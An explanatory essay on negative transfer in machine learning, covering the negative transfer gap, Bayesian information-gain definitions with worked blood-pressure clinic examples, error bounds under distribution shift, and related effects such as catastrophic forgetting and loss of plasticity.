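# Negative transfer: how knowledge from a related task can slow or mislead a learner

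## What transfer learning is and when it counts as harmful

Transfer learning uses data or training from one task, called the source task, to improve performance on another, called the target task. People use it when target data are scarce or expensive, and it often helps a great deal. Negative transfer occurs when a learner does worse on the target task because of what it took from the source. The idea of transfer comes from educational psychology. *A Survey on Negative Transfer* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2020) dates the first machine-learning study of negative transfer to 2005.

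*Proxy-informed Bayesian transfer learning with unknown sources* (Sloman, Martinelli and Kaski, 2024) opens with a medical example. Doctors want to predict how well a treatment will work at a new clinic, using records from other clinics. Predicting outcomes at the old clinics is the source task, and predicting them at the new one is the target task. The treatment's own effect is the same everywhere, so it is a shared parameter, written θ, with true value θ*. Outcomes also depend on the quality of care at each clinic and on whether its patients took their medicine. These are source-specific effects, written ψ, and they do not carry over to the new clinic. Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure by 5 points (θ* = 5) and excellent nursing at the old clinic lowers it by another 5 (ψ = 5). The old records then show an average fall of about 10 points.

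A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, the probabilities it gives to values of θ before seeing the records, and updates it to a posterior, the probabilities it gives them afterwards. Suppose the prior gives θ = 5 and θ = 10 equal probability, the recorded average is exactly 10, and chance variation in that average has a standard deviation of 2.5. A learner that knows about the nursing raises its probability for the true value, θ = 5, from 50% to 88%. If it instead assumes the nursing contributed nothing, the same records and arithmetic lower that probability to 12%. Sloman, Bharti and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Active Learning in the Presence of Nuisance Parameters*, describe this error in a simple linear model, where a learner that expects small source-specific effects and then sees large outcomes attributes the excess to the shared parameter.

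The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures such a mismatch. It is the average, over real data, of the log of the ratio of the real probability to the model's probability. It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. In the example, the real averages are centred on 10, while the mistaken learner's model, given the true θ, predicts averages centred on 5. For two bell curves of equal width, the divergence is the squared distance between the centres divided by twice the variance, so here it is 25/12.5 = 2.

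### How knowledge gets from source to target

The crudest method is to pool the records of both tasks and fit one model. A Bayesian can instead fit the source first and use the posterior for θ as the prior for the target task. Suder, Xu and Dunson (2023), in *Bayesian Transfer Learning*, show that under ordinary independence assumptions this is equivalent to pooling, since source and target records carry equal weight. That is fine if θ is identical in both tasks, but if it is only similar, a large source dataset can overwhelm the evidence from a small target dataset. A "power prior" reduces the source's influence by raising its likelihood to a power between 0 (no transfer) and 1 (equal weight). At a power of 0.1, a thousand source records count for about as much as a hundred target records.

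Neural networks mostly carry knowledge over in their weights. Engineers train a network on a large source dataset, then continue training it from those weights on the target task, a step called fine-tuning. *Deep transfer learning for image classification* (Plested and Gedeon, 2022) describes a source dataset of 1.3 million images and medical target datasets that often have only hundreds of labelled images. Training on so few images involves few updates, so the weights stay close to their pretrained values. This protects the network from fitting noise in the small target set, but it also means that fine-tuning may never fully undo a feature that was wrong for the target.

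Engineers can also share only some features. Lower layers of an image network tend to respond to general patterns and higher layers to task-specific ones, so one option is to copy the lower layers and train the rest from scratch. Plested and Gedeon expect less negative transfer when engineers copy fewer layers, though they found little work that tests this. Another option is to train a single feature extractor on both tasks at once.

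In a newer form of transfer, coding agents can store notes from past tasks and retrieve them for new ones, without changing the model's weights. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) examined tasks that agents solved without such notes but failed with them. One cause was that the agent retrieved notes that resembled the new task on the surface but were irrelevant to its structure.

### The negative transfer gap

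One way to define harm is by the learner's beliefs, as a fall in the probability it gives to θ*. The more common way is by performance. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*, take an algorithm A, source data S and target data T, and write R for the expected error on the target task. The negative transfer gap is

R(A(S, T)) − R(A(∅, T)),

where ∅ means that the algorithm gets no source data. Above zero, the source did harm. A model that errs on 30% of target cases with the source and on 25% without it has a gap of +5 points.

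Wang and colleagues compare the same algorithm with and without the source, and they argue for this by ruling out two alternatives. The first compares the best possible algorithm given the source against the best possible one without it. Negative transfer would then never occur, because an algorithm can always ignore the source. The second compares a particular algorithm against the best target-only one. A mediocre algorithm would then count as showing negative transfer even if it made no use of the source.

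The baseline for judging harm is a learner trained only on target data, not the learner as it was before it saw the source data. The two are the same when there are no target data. Otherwise, a model can perform far better than it did before it saw the source data and still perform worse than a model trained on target data alone.

### What decides the sign of the gap

Wang and colleagues name three factors that affect negative transfer: the algorithm, the amount of labelled target data, and the difference between the joint distributions of the source and target tasks (how often each input occurs with each label).

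They used photographs of 31 kinds of object, with images from Amazon's website as the source and images from a digital SLR camera as the target. To vary the difference between tasks, they corrupted a chosen share of the source images with noise, rotation and flips, and independently gave the same proportion random labels. They used DANN, an algorithm that trains its feature extractor against a second network, which is trained to distinguish source images from target images, until the second network can no longer do so. With labels on 10% of the target training images, the gap was −28.4 points for an uncorrupted source and −4.4 at a corruption rate of 0.3. At 0.7 it was +1.2, too close to zero to mean much given the spread between repeats, and at 0.9 it was +18.4.

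Wrong labels seem to matter more than corrupted images. On an easier pair, webcam to SLR, with 30% of target labels, corrupting every source image but none of the labels left the gap at −6.5. Corrupting both images and labels at a rate of 0.9 raised it to +8.2. This is only one pair, and an unusually similar one, so the contrast is suggestive at best.

The effect of target labels is clearest with the undamaged Amazon source. The table shows DANN's percentage accuracy on the SLR images, with the target-only column calculated from the other two.

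| Target training images with labels | With source | Target only | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.2 | 2.5 | −73.7 |
| 10% | 78.6 | 50.2 | −28.4 |
| 30% | 80.2 | 78.7 | −1.5 |
| 50% | 84.5 | 89.1 | +4.6 |

The source never changed, and accuracy with it rose in every row. What changed was the alternative. With no labels the target-only learner is guessing among 31 categories, and almost any source beats that. With half the labels it no longer needs help. (Outside a benchmark, a practitioner with no target labels could not compute the gap at all, as Zhang and colleagues point out.)

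A similar pattern appears in software bug localization, where a model reads a bug report and ranks a project's files by how likely they are to contain the bug. Rao and Chimalakonda (2026), in *Cross-Project Bug Localization*, tested three such models on 63 pairs of source and target projects. They compared training on the source plus about 20% of the target's labelled bugs with training on that 20% alone. For two of the models, the source helped less when the target project had more bug reports (rank correlations of −0.65 and −0.56). The third showed no clear relation.

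Target labels can also reduce negative transfer, because an algorithm can use them to identify which source data fit the target. Wang and colleagues built a version of DANN that weights each source example by how much its image and label together resemble target data. In the last row of the table, this version changed the gap from +4.6 to −4.1.

The same source data can help one algorithm and harm another. Wang and colleagues tested several methods on one transfer, from photographed house numbers to handwritten digits, with a source corruption rate of 0.7 and at most three labelled target images per digit. The source data helped DAN (gap −4.4) and GTA (−6.8) but harmed DANN (+7.7) and ADDA (+12.2). Without the source data, all four scored between 74% and 76%, so the differences come from how each method used that data.

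DANN's weakness comes from forcing source and target features to overlap completely, even when some source images have no counterpart in the target. If a source image of a 3 is labeled 7, DANN has to place it on top of some target image in feature space. The classifier, trained to label that point a 7, then mislabels the target image too. DAN, by contrast, only adds a penalty on a statistical distance between the two sets of features. Wang and colleagues suggest, as one possible explanation, that methods with more power to match the two domains are harmed more when the domains should not match.

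Rao and Chimalakonda found an even sharper split between models. They scored each model by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right file always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. With the web-publishing project wagtail as source and docker/compose as target, BLAZE's score rose from 0.437 to 0.453, while COOBA's fell from 0.445 to 0.205. COOBA uses the same adversarial technique as DANN, which fits Wang and colleagues' explanation, but the models differ in many other ways and each score comes from a single run. Across all 63 pairs, any two models had the same outcome (help, harm or no difference) only 44% to 54% of the time. It therefore makes little sense to call a source harmful without naming the algorithm.

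### Worse start, slower learning, worse final level

The gap compares two learners at one moment, and its sign can depend on when it is measured. A source can lower performance before any target training, lengthen the time needed to reach a given level, or lower the level at which performance stops improving. Researchers still report the first and last of these separately. For example, *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracks "jumpstart" and "asymptotic performance".

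The clinic example shows that a bad start can be temporary. Suppose the learner that fell to 12% now receives records from the new clinic that are as informative as the old ones, and knows how good the nursing there is. On average, the first batch only brings it back to even odds, where a target-only learner starts. It stays one batch behind the target-only learner, but with enough batches both settle on 5.

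*Sharing Corrections across Tasks* (2026) gives an example of a worse start. It trained a module on two source tasks to edit the actions of a pretrained robot policy. Success on those two tasks rose from 18% to 87%, but on 18 other tasks, with no further training, it fell from 23.00% to 5.44%. The baseline is the policy before the source training, so the result does not show whether the edited policy would also learn the other tasks more slowly or end up worse at them.

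Source data that helps little on its own can still improve a model when combined with target data. TRANP-CNN, the third model in Rao and Chimalakonda's study, scored 0.038 when trained only on source projects, barely above the 0.029 of the raw search results it was re-ranking. It scored 0.214 when trained on source and target bugs together, compared with 0.165 when trained on target bugs alone.

The effect of transfer on final performance is harder to determine. In *Enhancing Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Motion Planning via Task Decomposition*, He, Romero-Cano and colleagues (2026) copied one layer of a network between simulated robot-arm tasks, then trained the whole network as usual. The success rate rose from 0.73 to 0.95 on sliding an object past an obstacle, but fell from 0.67 to 0.57 on picking up and placing an object near an obstacle. That drop could easily be noise, since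 there were only three runs per condition and the standard deviations were above 0.2. They also caution that faster learning on the target task does not necessarily mean less training overall, because the source task requires training too.

Transfer can give a learner a head start on a task and still leave it with worse final performance. *To Retain or to Adapt?* (2026) derives a condition under which starting near the average of its tasks' solutions helps a learner only if each task is short enough. On a long task, the lasting bias from that starting point outweighs the early benefit.

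### Forgetting and loss of plasticity

Catastrophic forgetting resembles negative transfer, but it harms the source task, and the network may still do well on the target. The network gets worse at old tasks as it learns new ones because the updates for the new task overwrite what it had learned. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) distinguishes forward transfer, the effect of learning one task on later tasks, from backward transfer, its effect on earlier ones. Negative transfer as measured by the gap is a forward effect, but *Graceful Forgetting in Generative Language Models* (2025) notes that in research on learning tasks in sequence, "negative transfer" can cover both directions.

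Loss of plasticity is a decline in a network's ability to learn anything new. *Addressing Loss of Plasticity and Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2024) treats it as separate from forgetting and observes that methods for maintaining plasticity generally do not address forgetting. Loss of plasticity is easier to confuse with negative transfer, since both make a previously trained network learn a new task worse than a fresh one would. The difference is that negative transfer depends on what the network learned before.

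Ahn, Hyeon and colleagues (2024), in *Reset & Distill*, tested this with simulated robot tasks. Two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, SAC and PPO, each learned the push-wall task almost perfectly from scratch, but both failed at it completely after first learning another task, sweep-into. Four published remedies for plasticity loss left success far below the from-scratch level. The same networks then did much better on a third task, window-close, than they had on push-wall, which would be odd if they had lost the ability to learn. Some internal signs of plasticity loss appeared during push-wall while others pointed the other way, so plasticity loss may have contributed to the failure. In a further 780 two-task runs, the size of the harm varied with the tasks, their order and the algorithm, and PPO generally suffered more than SAC.

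## Defining negative transfer by what the learner believes

The negative transfer gap measures harm by errors on the target task. Sloman, Martinelli and Kaski instead measure it by the learner's beliefs about the shared parameter, θ*. To predict outcomes at a new clinic, for example, a learner needs to know both the drug's effect, which is θ*, and the new clinic's own effect. In their setup, the old clinics' records carry no information about the new clinic's own effect, so they can help only by moving the learner's beliefs towards θ*.

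### Information gain

The measure of that movement is the information gain:

IG(θ*) = E[ log( p(θ* | d) / p(θ*) ) ]

Here p(θ*) is the prior probability of the true value and p(θ* | d) is its posterior probability after source data d. E averages over the source data generated by the true θ* and the true source-specific effect ψ. Transfer is positive if the gain is above zero and negative if it is zero or less. With natural logarithms, the gain is measured in nats, so 0.69 corresponds to doubling the probability of the true value and −0.69 to halving it. When θ is continuous, probability densities replace probabilities.

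Because information gain averages logarithms of probabilities, confident mistakes lower it sharply. For example, a learner might give the truth a probability of 50% at first, then 99% after seeing half of the possible datasets and 10% after seeing the other half. Its average probability for the truth rises to 54.5%, but its information gain is −0.46 nats, which counts as negative transfer. That classification seems right where confident errors do serious harm, and debatable elsewhere.

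### Splitting the gain into two mismatches

Sloman, Bharti and colleagues show that the gain is a difference between two Kullback–Leibler divergences. The derivation needs three distributions over source data:

- q(d) is how often the world really produces the data d.
- p(d | θ*) is what the learner would predict if it knew θ* but still had to average over its prior for ψ.
- p(d) is what the learner predicts overall, averaging over its priors for both θ and ψ.

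Bayes' rule gives p(θ* | d) = p(d | θ*) p(θ*) / p(d). Dividing both sides by the prior p(θ*) turns the ratio inside the gain into a ratio of predictions:

p(θ* | d) / p(θ*) = p(d | θ*) / p(d)

So the gain is the average of log p(d | θ*) − log p(d), taken over real data. Adding and subtracting log q(d) inside that average gives

IG(θ*) = E[ log( q(d) / p(d) ) ] − E[ log( q(d) / p(d | θ*) ) ] = KL(q ‖ p) − KL(q ‖ p_θ*),

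where p_θ* is shorthand for the prediction given θ*. In words, the gain is how badly the learner predicts the source data overall, minus how badly it would predict them if it knew θ*. Harm occurs when knowing the truth about θ would make the learner's predictions of the source data worse.

This happened to the learner that ignored the excellent nursing. Its prediction given θ* diverged from the real records by 2 nats, while its overall prediction, split evenly between 5 and 10, diverges by 0.34. Its gain is 0.34 − 2 = −1.66 nats. For the learner that knows about the nursing, the prediction given θ* has zero divergence. Its overall prediction, split evenly between 10 and 15, also diverges by 0.34, so its gain is +0.34 nats.

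### Why a correct model cannot lose on average

If the learner's likelihood is correct, meaning that its prediction given θ* exactly matches the real data, then KL(q ‖ p_θ*) is zero and the gain equals KL(q ‖ p), which cannot be negative. This holds however poor the prior for θ is, as long as it gives θ* some probability. The gain is zero only if the learner's overall prediction also matches the real data, in which case the data provide no evidence about whether θ* is the right value.

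A similar result holds for plain probabilities. Hart and Rinott (2020), in *Posterior Probabilities*, prove that the average posterior probability of the truth is never below its prior probability. They credit that inequality to earlier work, though none of the colleagues they asked knew of it. The reason is simple. If some data would raise the probability of the truth from 50% to 75%, then those data are 1.5 times as likely in the true world as the learner thought. Favourable data turn up more often than the learner expects, and misleading data less often. (The result about logarithms is slightly stronger and implies this one, since the log of an average is never below the average of the logs.)

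In a second paper with the same main title, Hart and Rinott (2022) follow beliefs as observations accumulate. Each observation raises the average belief in the true value. Belief in a particular false value can rise too, and with coin tosses it can go up and down many times before it fades. So a positive information gain does not mean that belief in every false value has fallen.

A learner with a correct likelihood is safe on average over everything it is unsure of, including ψ, but an old clinic has one particular standard of nursing, so its data can still mislead the learner. Hart and Rinott give an example with three states, α, β and γ, which the learner considers equally likely. The learner cares about a claim that is true in β and γ, so its belief in the claim starts at 66.7%. It then looks for a signal that appears with probability 3/8 in α, 3/4 in β and 1/2 in γ. Seeing the signal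 raises its belief to 76.9%, and not seeing it lowers its belief to 54.5%. If the true state is β, belief in the claim rises on average to 71.3%. If the true state is γ, belief falls on average to 65.7%, even though the claim is true and the learner's model is correct. In a transfer problem, the claim corresponds to θ and the choice between β and γ corresponds to ψ.

*Calibrating Bayesian Inference* (2025) makes the same point more strictly, arguing that if the true value is fixed, any prior that spreads its probability over several values is misspecified, and a guarantee that holds on average over that prior can fail.

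The failures need not be rare. Sloman, Bharti and colleagues simulated three kinds of problem, drawing 10,000 pairs of θ* and ψ in each from the learner's own prior. The gain was negative for 42% of the pairs in a linear model, 25% in a model of human preferences and 58% in a Gaussian process regression, a method for fitting smooth curves. The 58% is the least certain because the simulation error was larger there. In the linear and preference models, these failures occurred even though the learner used the experiment it expected to be most informative about θ. The researchers designed the problems so that θ and ψ were hard to tell apart, so these percentages are little guide to how often the gain is negative in practice.

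### A worked example

A small example makes it possible to calculate all of this exactly. The learner sees one source record,

y = θ + ψ + noise,

where the noise has variance 1. Writing N(m, v) for a bell curve with mean m and variance v, the learner's priors are θ ~ N(0, 2) and ψ ~ N(0, 1). The truth is θ* = 1, and ψ has some fixed value that the learner does not know. The three distributions are then:

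- Real records follow N(1 + ψ, 1).
- Given θ*, the learner predicts N(1, 2), because its uncertainty about ψ adds 1 to the variance.
- Overall, the learner predicts N(0, 4), because its uncertainty about θ adds another 2.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence of N(a, s²) from N(b, t²) is ln(t/s) + (s² + (a − b)²)/(2t²) − 1/2. Putting in the numbers gives

KL(q ‖ p) = 0.693 + (1 + (1 + ψ)²)/8 − 0.5

KL(q ‖ p_θ*) = 0.347 + (1 + ψ²)/4 − 0.5

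and subtracting the lower line from the upper one leaves

IG = 0.347 + (2ψ − ψ²)/8 nats.

Setting this to zero gives ψ = 1 ± 1.94, so the source does harm when ψ is below about −0.94 or above about 2.94. At ψ = 4, the gain is −0.65 nats, which roughly halves the geometric mean of the density at θ*.

The range is lopsided, and the best value of ψ is 1 rather than 0. After seeing y, the learner's posterior for θ is N(y/2, 1). The learner halves y because its prior for θ is centred on 0 and it expects only half of the variance in y to come from θ. With ψ = 0, y averages 1 and the estimate averages 0.5, which is too low. With ψ = 1, y averages 2 and the estimate averages 1, which is correct. An effect that the learner knows nothing about can therefore help if it happens to cancel the pull of the prior. The size of ψ alone also does not determine whether a source is harmful, since ψ = −1 does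 harm here and ψ = +2 does not.

When ψ = 0, the learner's best guess about the source-specific effect is exactly right, but KL(q ‖ p_θ*) is still about 0.10 because the learner allows for variation in ψ that the real source does not have. This is misspecification in the strict sense used in *Calibrating Bayesian Inference*, but the gain is still 0.35, so it is harmless here.

If ψ really is drawn from N(0, 1), the learner's likelihood is correct and its average gain is 0.22 nats, but about 17% of draws fall in the harmful range. A hospital group with many old clinics could rely on the average, but a doctor with records from a single clinic could not, because that clinic might be one of the harmful draws.

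### Where the definitions disagree

At ψ = 2.8 the gain is 0.347 − 0.280, or about +0.07 nats, so transfer is positive by this definition. But the same learner's best estimate of θ gets slightly worse. Before the record, the estimate is the prior mean, 0, and its squared error is 1. After the record, the estimate averages 1.9 with variance 0.25, so its mean squared error is 0.9² + 0.25 = 1.06.

Both results are correct. The record cuts the variance of the learner's beliefs from 2 to 1, which raises their density at θ* even though their centre has moved a little further away. In this example the gain is 0.597 minus half the mean squared error, so it falls to zero when the squared error reaches 1.19, not 1. Someone who needs a single dose recommendation would probably prefer squared error, while the gain would suit someone who needs accurate probabilities.

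The threshold for harm depends on how negative transfer is defined. In the same example, suppose the target clinic is known to have no effect of its own, so its records follow N(1, 1). The table shows where harm begins under four criteria.

| Criterion for harm | Harm if ψ is below | Harm if ψ is above |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of θ has a larger squared error than before the source record | −0.73 | 2.73 |
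| Target outcomes get a lower average log probability than before the source record | −0.89 | 2.89 |
| Information gain about θ* is zero or less | −0.94 | 2.94 |
| Estimate from one source and one target record has a larger squared error than one from the target record alone | −0.97 | 2.97 |

The thresholds are reassuringly close in this very mild example, but the clinics show that a learner's beliefs can get much worse while its predictions get much better. The learner that ignored the nursing lowered its probability for the drug's true effect of 5 points from 50% to 12%. Suppose the new clinic's nursing is just as good as the old one's, so blood pressure there also falls by 10 points. The learner predicted a fall of 7.5 points before seeing the old records and predicts 9.4 afterwards. Its prediction improves because it ignores the nursing at both clinics and the two errors cancel.

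A learner's belief can also become more accurate while its prediction gets worse. A learner that knows about the old clinic's nursing, but wrongly assumes that the new clinic's nursing contributes nothing, raises its probability for the true effect to 88%. Yet its prediction for the new clinic falls from 7.5 to 5.6, further from the real 10.

The definition assumes that better knowledge of θ* leads to better predictions, which requires the learner to be roughly right about the target's own effect. When the learner is, information gain is the more useful measure, because correct beliefs about the drug carry over to every later clinic, while a lucky cancellation of errors does not. When the only goal is to do well on one target task, I would trust the performance measure, because it counts the errors that people care about.

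In their treatment examples, Sloman, Martinelli and Kaski use "negative transfer" more loosely, to mean that a learner comes to believe a treatment has the opposite of its true effect. A learner can have a negative gain without meeting this criterion. At ψ = 4 in the worked example, the gain is well below zero, but the learner's average estimate is 2.5, which has the right sign and is too large.

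### Problems with the definition

The gain is an average over datasets, so it does not show whether the one dataset a practitioner has did harm. At ψ = 0 the average gain is 0.35 nats, but about 12% of possible records still lower the density at θ*. At ψ = 3.2 the average gain is −0.13 nats, but nearly half of possible records raise that density.

Counting a gain of exactly zero as harm is odd. Under this rule, an empty source causes negative transfer, and so does one that the learner ignores, because both have a gain of zero. In the earlier paper, Sloman, Bharti and colleagues count only a gain below zero as harmful, which fits both ordinary usage and the negative transfer gap. The choice makes no practical difference in most problems, because a gain of exactly zero is rare unless the source is uninformative.

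A more serious difficulty is that computing the gain requires knowing θ*. In a simulation the researcher chooses θ*, but with real data it is what the learner is trying to find. Sloman, Martinelli and Kaski faced this problem with data from 24 studies of treatments to help people stop smoking. They treated each study in turn as the target and the other 23 as the source. The treatments' true effects are unknown, so instead of computing information gain they compared how well two learners predicted the outcomes in the target study. One was an ordinary Bayesian learner, and the other used their own method, which gives more weight to source records that resemble the target task.

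Their method predicted better in most of the 24 cases and much worse in a few. But both learners used the source data, and the comparison included no learner without it. The result therefore shows which way of using the source was better, and leaves open whether the source did harm to either. (They did not expect much negative transfer in this dataset anyway.)

The last problem is that information gain and the negative transfer gap use different baselines, which can give opposite answers. Information gain compares the learner with itself before it saw the source, whereas the gap compares it with a target-only learner. At ψ = 2.8 in the worked example, the source record alone raises the squared error from 1 to 1.06. If the learner also has one target record, adding the source record lowers the squared error from 0.56 to 0.52. The source record brings a bias, but the target record offsets much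 of it, and the two together leave less random error than the target record alone.

The opposite reversal occurred in the photograph experiment by Wang and colleagues, where a learner improved on its starting point but did worse than the target-only learner.

When there are target data, this problem is easy to fix by dividing by the probability that a target-only learner gives to θ* instead of by the prior. At ψ = 2.8 with one target record, the gain defined this way is about +0.05 nats, which agrees with the fall in squared error. Calculating it still requires knowing θ*.

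### Measuring the distance to the target instead

Sloman, Caprio and Kaski (2026), in *Epistemic Errors of Imperfect Multitask Learners When Distributions Shift*, avoid θ* altogether. They compare the learner's predictions with the true distribution of outcomes in the target task, using the total variation distance. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Writing P̂ for the learner's prediction and Q for the true target distribution, the learner's epistemic error is

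e = d_TV(P̂, Q).

An error is epistemic if more knowledge could remove it. A learner with perfectly accurate probabilities has zero epistemic error, but its ordinary prediction error is still positive if the outcomes are noisy.

In the worked example, target outcomes follow N(1, 1), and the learner predicts N(0, 3) before seeing the source record. The two distributions differ most on the probability of an outcome between −0.05 and 3.05, which is truly 83% but 47% according to the learner. The epistemic error is the difference, 0.36. A source record of 3.8 changes the prediction to N(1.9, 2) and lowers the error to 0.32, while a record of 4.2 changes it to N(2.1, 2) and raises the error to 0.37. Unlike information gain, this measure applies to a single dataset, and it includes any mistake about the target's own effect. However, calculating it requires the true target distribution, which is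 no easier to obtain than θ*.

The main result is a limit on how large the error can be when the learner trains on several source tasks and then meets a randomly chosen target task:

Pr( e ≥ α + B + C + D ) ≤ V/α²

B, C and D stand for the three sources of error:

- B, model restrictions, is the distance between the average source distribution and the closest model that the learner is able to choose.
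- C, scarce data, is the distance between that closest model and the prediction the learner actually makes.
- D, distribution shift, is the distance between the average source distribution and the average target distribution.

V is the largest variance, across target tasks, in the probability of any one event, so it measures how much the target tasks differ from one another. The margin α can be any positive number, and a larger α makes the statement weaker but more certain. Suppose B is 0.05, C is 0.10, D is 0.20, V is 0.01 and α is 0.3. Then the probability that the error is 0.65 or more is at most 11%.

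The proof uses the triangle inequality to show that the distance from the learner's prediction to the target is at most the sum of four distances, which run from the prediction to the closest model, from that model to the average source, from the average source to the average target, and from the average target to the particular one. It bounds the last distance with Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a quantity falls far from its average.

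Reducing one of the three terms can increase another. Adding records from many distant clinics reduces C, but it increases D if those clinics are unlike the target. A larger neural network can reduce B, but it needs more data, so C may rise. A variant of the bound replaces D with a measure of how much better the learner's closest model fits the source than the target. This measure is never larger than D, and it is negative when the model fits the target better than the source, as a simple model sometimes does.

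#### The bound is weakest where harm occurs

Sloman, Caprio and Kaski say that negative transfer occurs when predictions closer to the source distribution have larger errors on the target than predictions further away. The learner would then do better to stay away from the source, and a bound that goes by way of the source greatly overstates the error. They acknowledge that this makes the bound least useful to the learners who most need guidance.

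A simulated linear regression illustrated this, using a learner whose prior was centred on zero. When the source coefficient was −1 and the target coefficient was +1, more source data pulled the learner away from the target, and its error rose above that of the same learner with less source data. In a different setup, the source coefficient was 2 and the target coefficient was 1. A learner starting from 0 then passes the target on its way to the source, so harm should appear only after enough source data.

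They also created different tasks from a dataset of iris flowers by scrambling some of the species labels. They compared a learner trained on one source task of 147 records with a learner trained on ten such tasks. Harm, measured as the extra error of the learner with ten tasks, was greater where the bound was looser, even after they adjusted for distribution shift. I would not put much weight on that correlation. Harm and looseness are both calculated by subtracting the error of the learner with one task, so any chance variation in that error moves both in the same direction.

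Their definition of negative transfer also does not account for how a learner uses the source. Suppose the nursing at the new clinic contributes nothing, so outcomes there are centred on 5 while the old clinic's are centred on 10. Predictions close to the old clinic's outcomes are then bad for the new one, which counts as negative transfer. But a learner that knows about the nursing can subtract its effect, learn that the drug lowers blood pressure by 5 points, and predict the new clinic's outcomes with an error that approaches zero given enough records. The distance between the two clinics' distributions is 0.68, and it enters the bound twice, once in C because the learner's prediction is far from the source and once in D. The total is 1.37, which is uninformative because the distance being bounded cannot exceed 1.

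A learner can rarely compute these terms, because they depend on the closest model and the true average distributions, which are unknown. A learner that had them would already have solved the problem. With some target records, the learner can estimate D, though perhaps only after it is in use. Total variation distance is also hard to calculate, so Sloman, Caprio and Kaski replaced it in their regression simulations with an upper limit, the square root of half the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For the two clinics the divergence is 2, so the limit is 1, which is uninformative because total variation distance never exceeds 1.

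## Theory: how wrong assumptions about the source mislead a Bayesian learner

The old clinic's records show only the combined effect of the drug and the nursing, so the learner has to use its priors to divide the credit between them. Suppose it expects the drug to lower blood pressure by 5 points, with a standard deviation of 2, and the nursing to have no effect, with a standard deviation of 1. A large set of records then shows a fall of 10 points, 5 more than the learner expected. With bell-curve priors, Bayes' rule divides the extra 5 points in proportion to the prior variances, here 4 to 1. The learner credits 4 of them to the drug and concludes that the drug lowers blood pressure by 9 points, when the truth is 5. A second learner with the two standard deviations swapped would conclude 6. It makes the same wrong guess about the nursing but is less sure of it, so its mistake about the drug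 is smaller.

Sloman, Bharti and colleagues stress that this can happen even when the learner has the right formula for how the drug, the nursing and chance combine, and only its prior for the nursing is wrong. This error is easier to correct than a wrong formula, because information about the nursing can fix it. For example, records of untreated patients at the same clinic would show the effect of the nursing alone.

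### An upper limit on the gain

Information gain is the learner's overall misfit to the source data minus its misfit given θ*. The misfit given θ*, KL(q ‖ p_θ*), is the misspecification of the likelihood, written Δ here. Anything that raises Δ can also raise the overall misfit, because the overall prediction p is an average over all values of θ, including θ*. More misspecification therefore does not necessarily mean less gain.

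Sloman, Bharti and colleagues separate the two in their Theorem 4.5. Let w be the prior probability of values of θ near θ*, and let p̃ be the prediction the learner would make if it ruled those values out. Then

IG(θ*) ≤ (1 − w) × ( KL(q ‖ p̃) − Δ ).

The proof is short when θ is discrete. The overall prediction is then p = w p_θ* + (1 − w) p̃. The log of an average is never below the average of the logs, so log p is at least w log p_θ* + (1 − w) log p̃. Substituting this into the definition of the gain gives the bound. When θ is continuous, the theorem also needs a smoothness assumption that treating every value close to θ* as θ* introduces only a small error.

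The table shows the bound for the learner from the first section that ignores the nursing and gives θ = 5 and θ = 10 equal probability. The true value of θ is 5, and the recorded average has a standard deviation of 2.5. Only the real effect of the nursing changes from row to row.

| Real effect of nursing (points) | Misspecification Δ | Upper bound on gain | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 2.00 | +3.00 | +0.68 |
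| 0 | 0.00 | +1.00 | +0.34 |
| 2.4 | 0.46 | +0.04 | −0.33 |
| 5 | 2.00 | −1.00 | −1.66 |

In the last row the bound is negative, so the source must do harm. In the other rows the bound is above zero, which is compatible with benefit or harm. With a nursing effect of 2.4 points, for example, the true value still fits the average slightly better than the false one does, and the bound is just above zero, yet the learner loses a third of a nat. A low Δ therefore does not guarantee that a source will help. Only Δ = 0 guarantees that the gain will not be negative.

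A high Δ does not guarantee harm either. Nursing that is 5 points worse than the learner assumed produces the same misspecification as nursing that is 5 points better, but it helps the learner because it moves the records even further from the false value of 10 than from the true value of 5. Sloman, Bharti and colleagues point out that KL(q ‖ p̃) does not depend on Δ. This is true of the formula, since p̃ leaves out θ*, but a change in the real nursing alters both quantities. In the table, KL(q ‖ p̃) falls from 8 in the first row to 0 in the last, and this difference separates the helpful source from the harmful one.

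### Harm without a limit

Theorem 4.8 gives conditions under which the gain can become arbitrarily negative. The source-specific effects must be unbounded in size. Beyond some point, making them more extreme must also raise Δ faster than it raises the overall misfit, by at least some fixed amount.

Both conditions hold in a linear model with bell-curve priors. The learner's overall prediction is wider than its prediction given θ*, because it also allows for uncertainty about θ. An extreme average is less surprising under the overall prediction than under the prediction given θ*, and the difference grows without limit as the average becomes more extreme. The learner in the table follows this pattern, with gains of −1.66, −5.3 and −13.3 nats at nursing effects of 5, 10 and 20 points. The 20-point effect typically leaves the true value with a probability of about one in a million. Sloman, Bharti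 and colleagues conclude that for any finite amount of later data, some source would mislead the learner too badly for those data to correct.

This is a worst case. Real cases are usually milder because, for example, nursing can't lower blood pressure by hundreds of points. The result also depends on how quickly the learner's probabilities fall as effects get more extreme. If its prior for the nursing effect has much heavier tails than a bell curve, the learner treats an extreme average as evidence that the clinic is unusual, and its belief about the drug ends up close to where it began.

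### A better prior for source-specific effects

Since Δ comes from a wrong prior for ψ, a better prior should reduce it. In Theorem 4.11, the learner uses a mixture of the real distribution of source-specific effects, with weight α, and its old prior, with weight 1 − α. The theorem shows that if the old prior causes harm, a lower bound on Δ falls as α rises.

As stated, the theorem is wrong for many ordinary models. When the outcomes the learner thinks possible are the same as those that can occur, as with any two normal distributions, the lower limit is zero for every α and so cannot fall. Even a falling lower limit would not prove that Δ falls.

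Fortunately, a simpler argument rescues the conclusion. With the mixed prior, the learner's prediction given θ* is α q + (1 − α) p_θ*. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is convex, which means that the divergence from a mixture is at most the mixture of the divergences, so

Δ(α) ≤ (1 − α) Δ(0).

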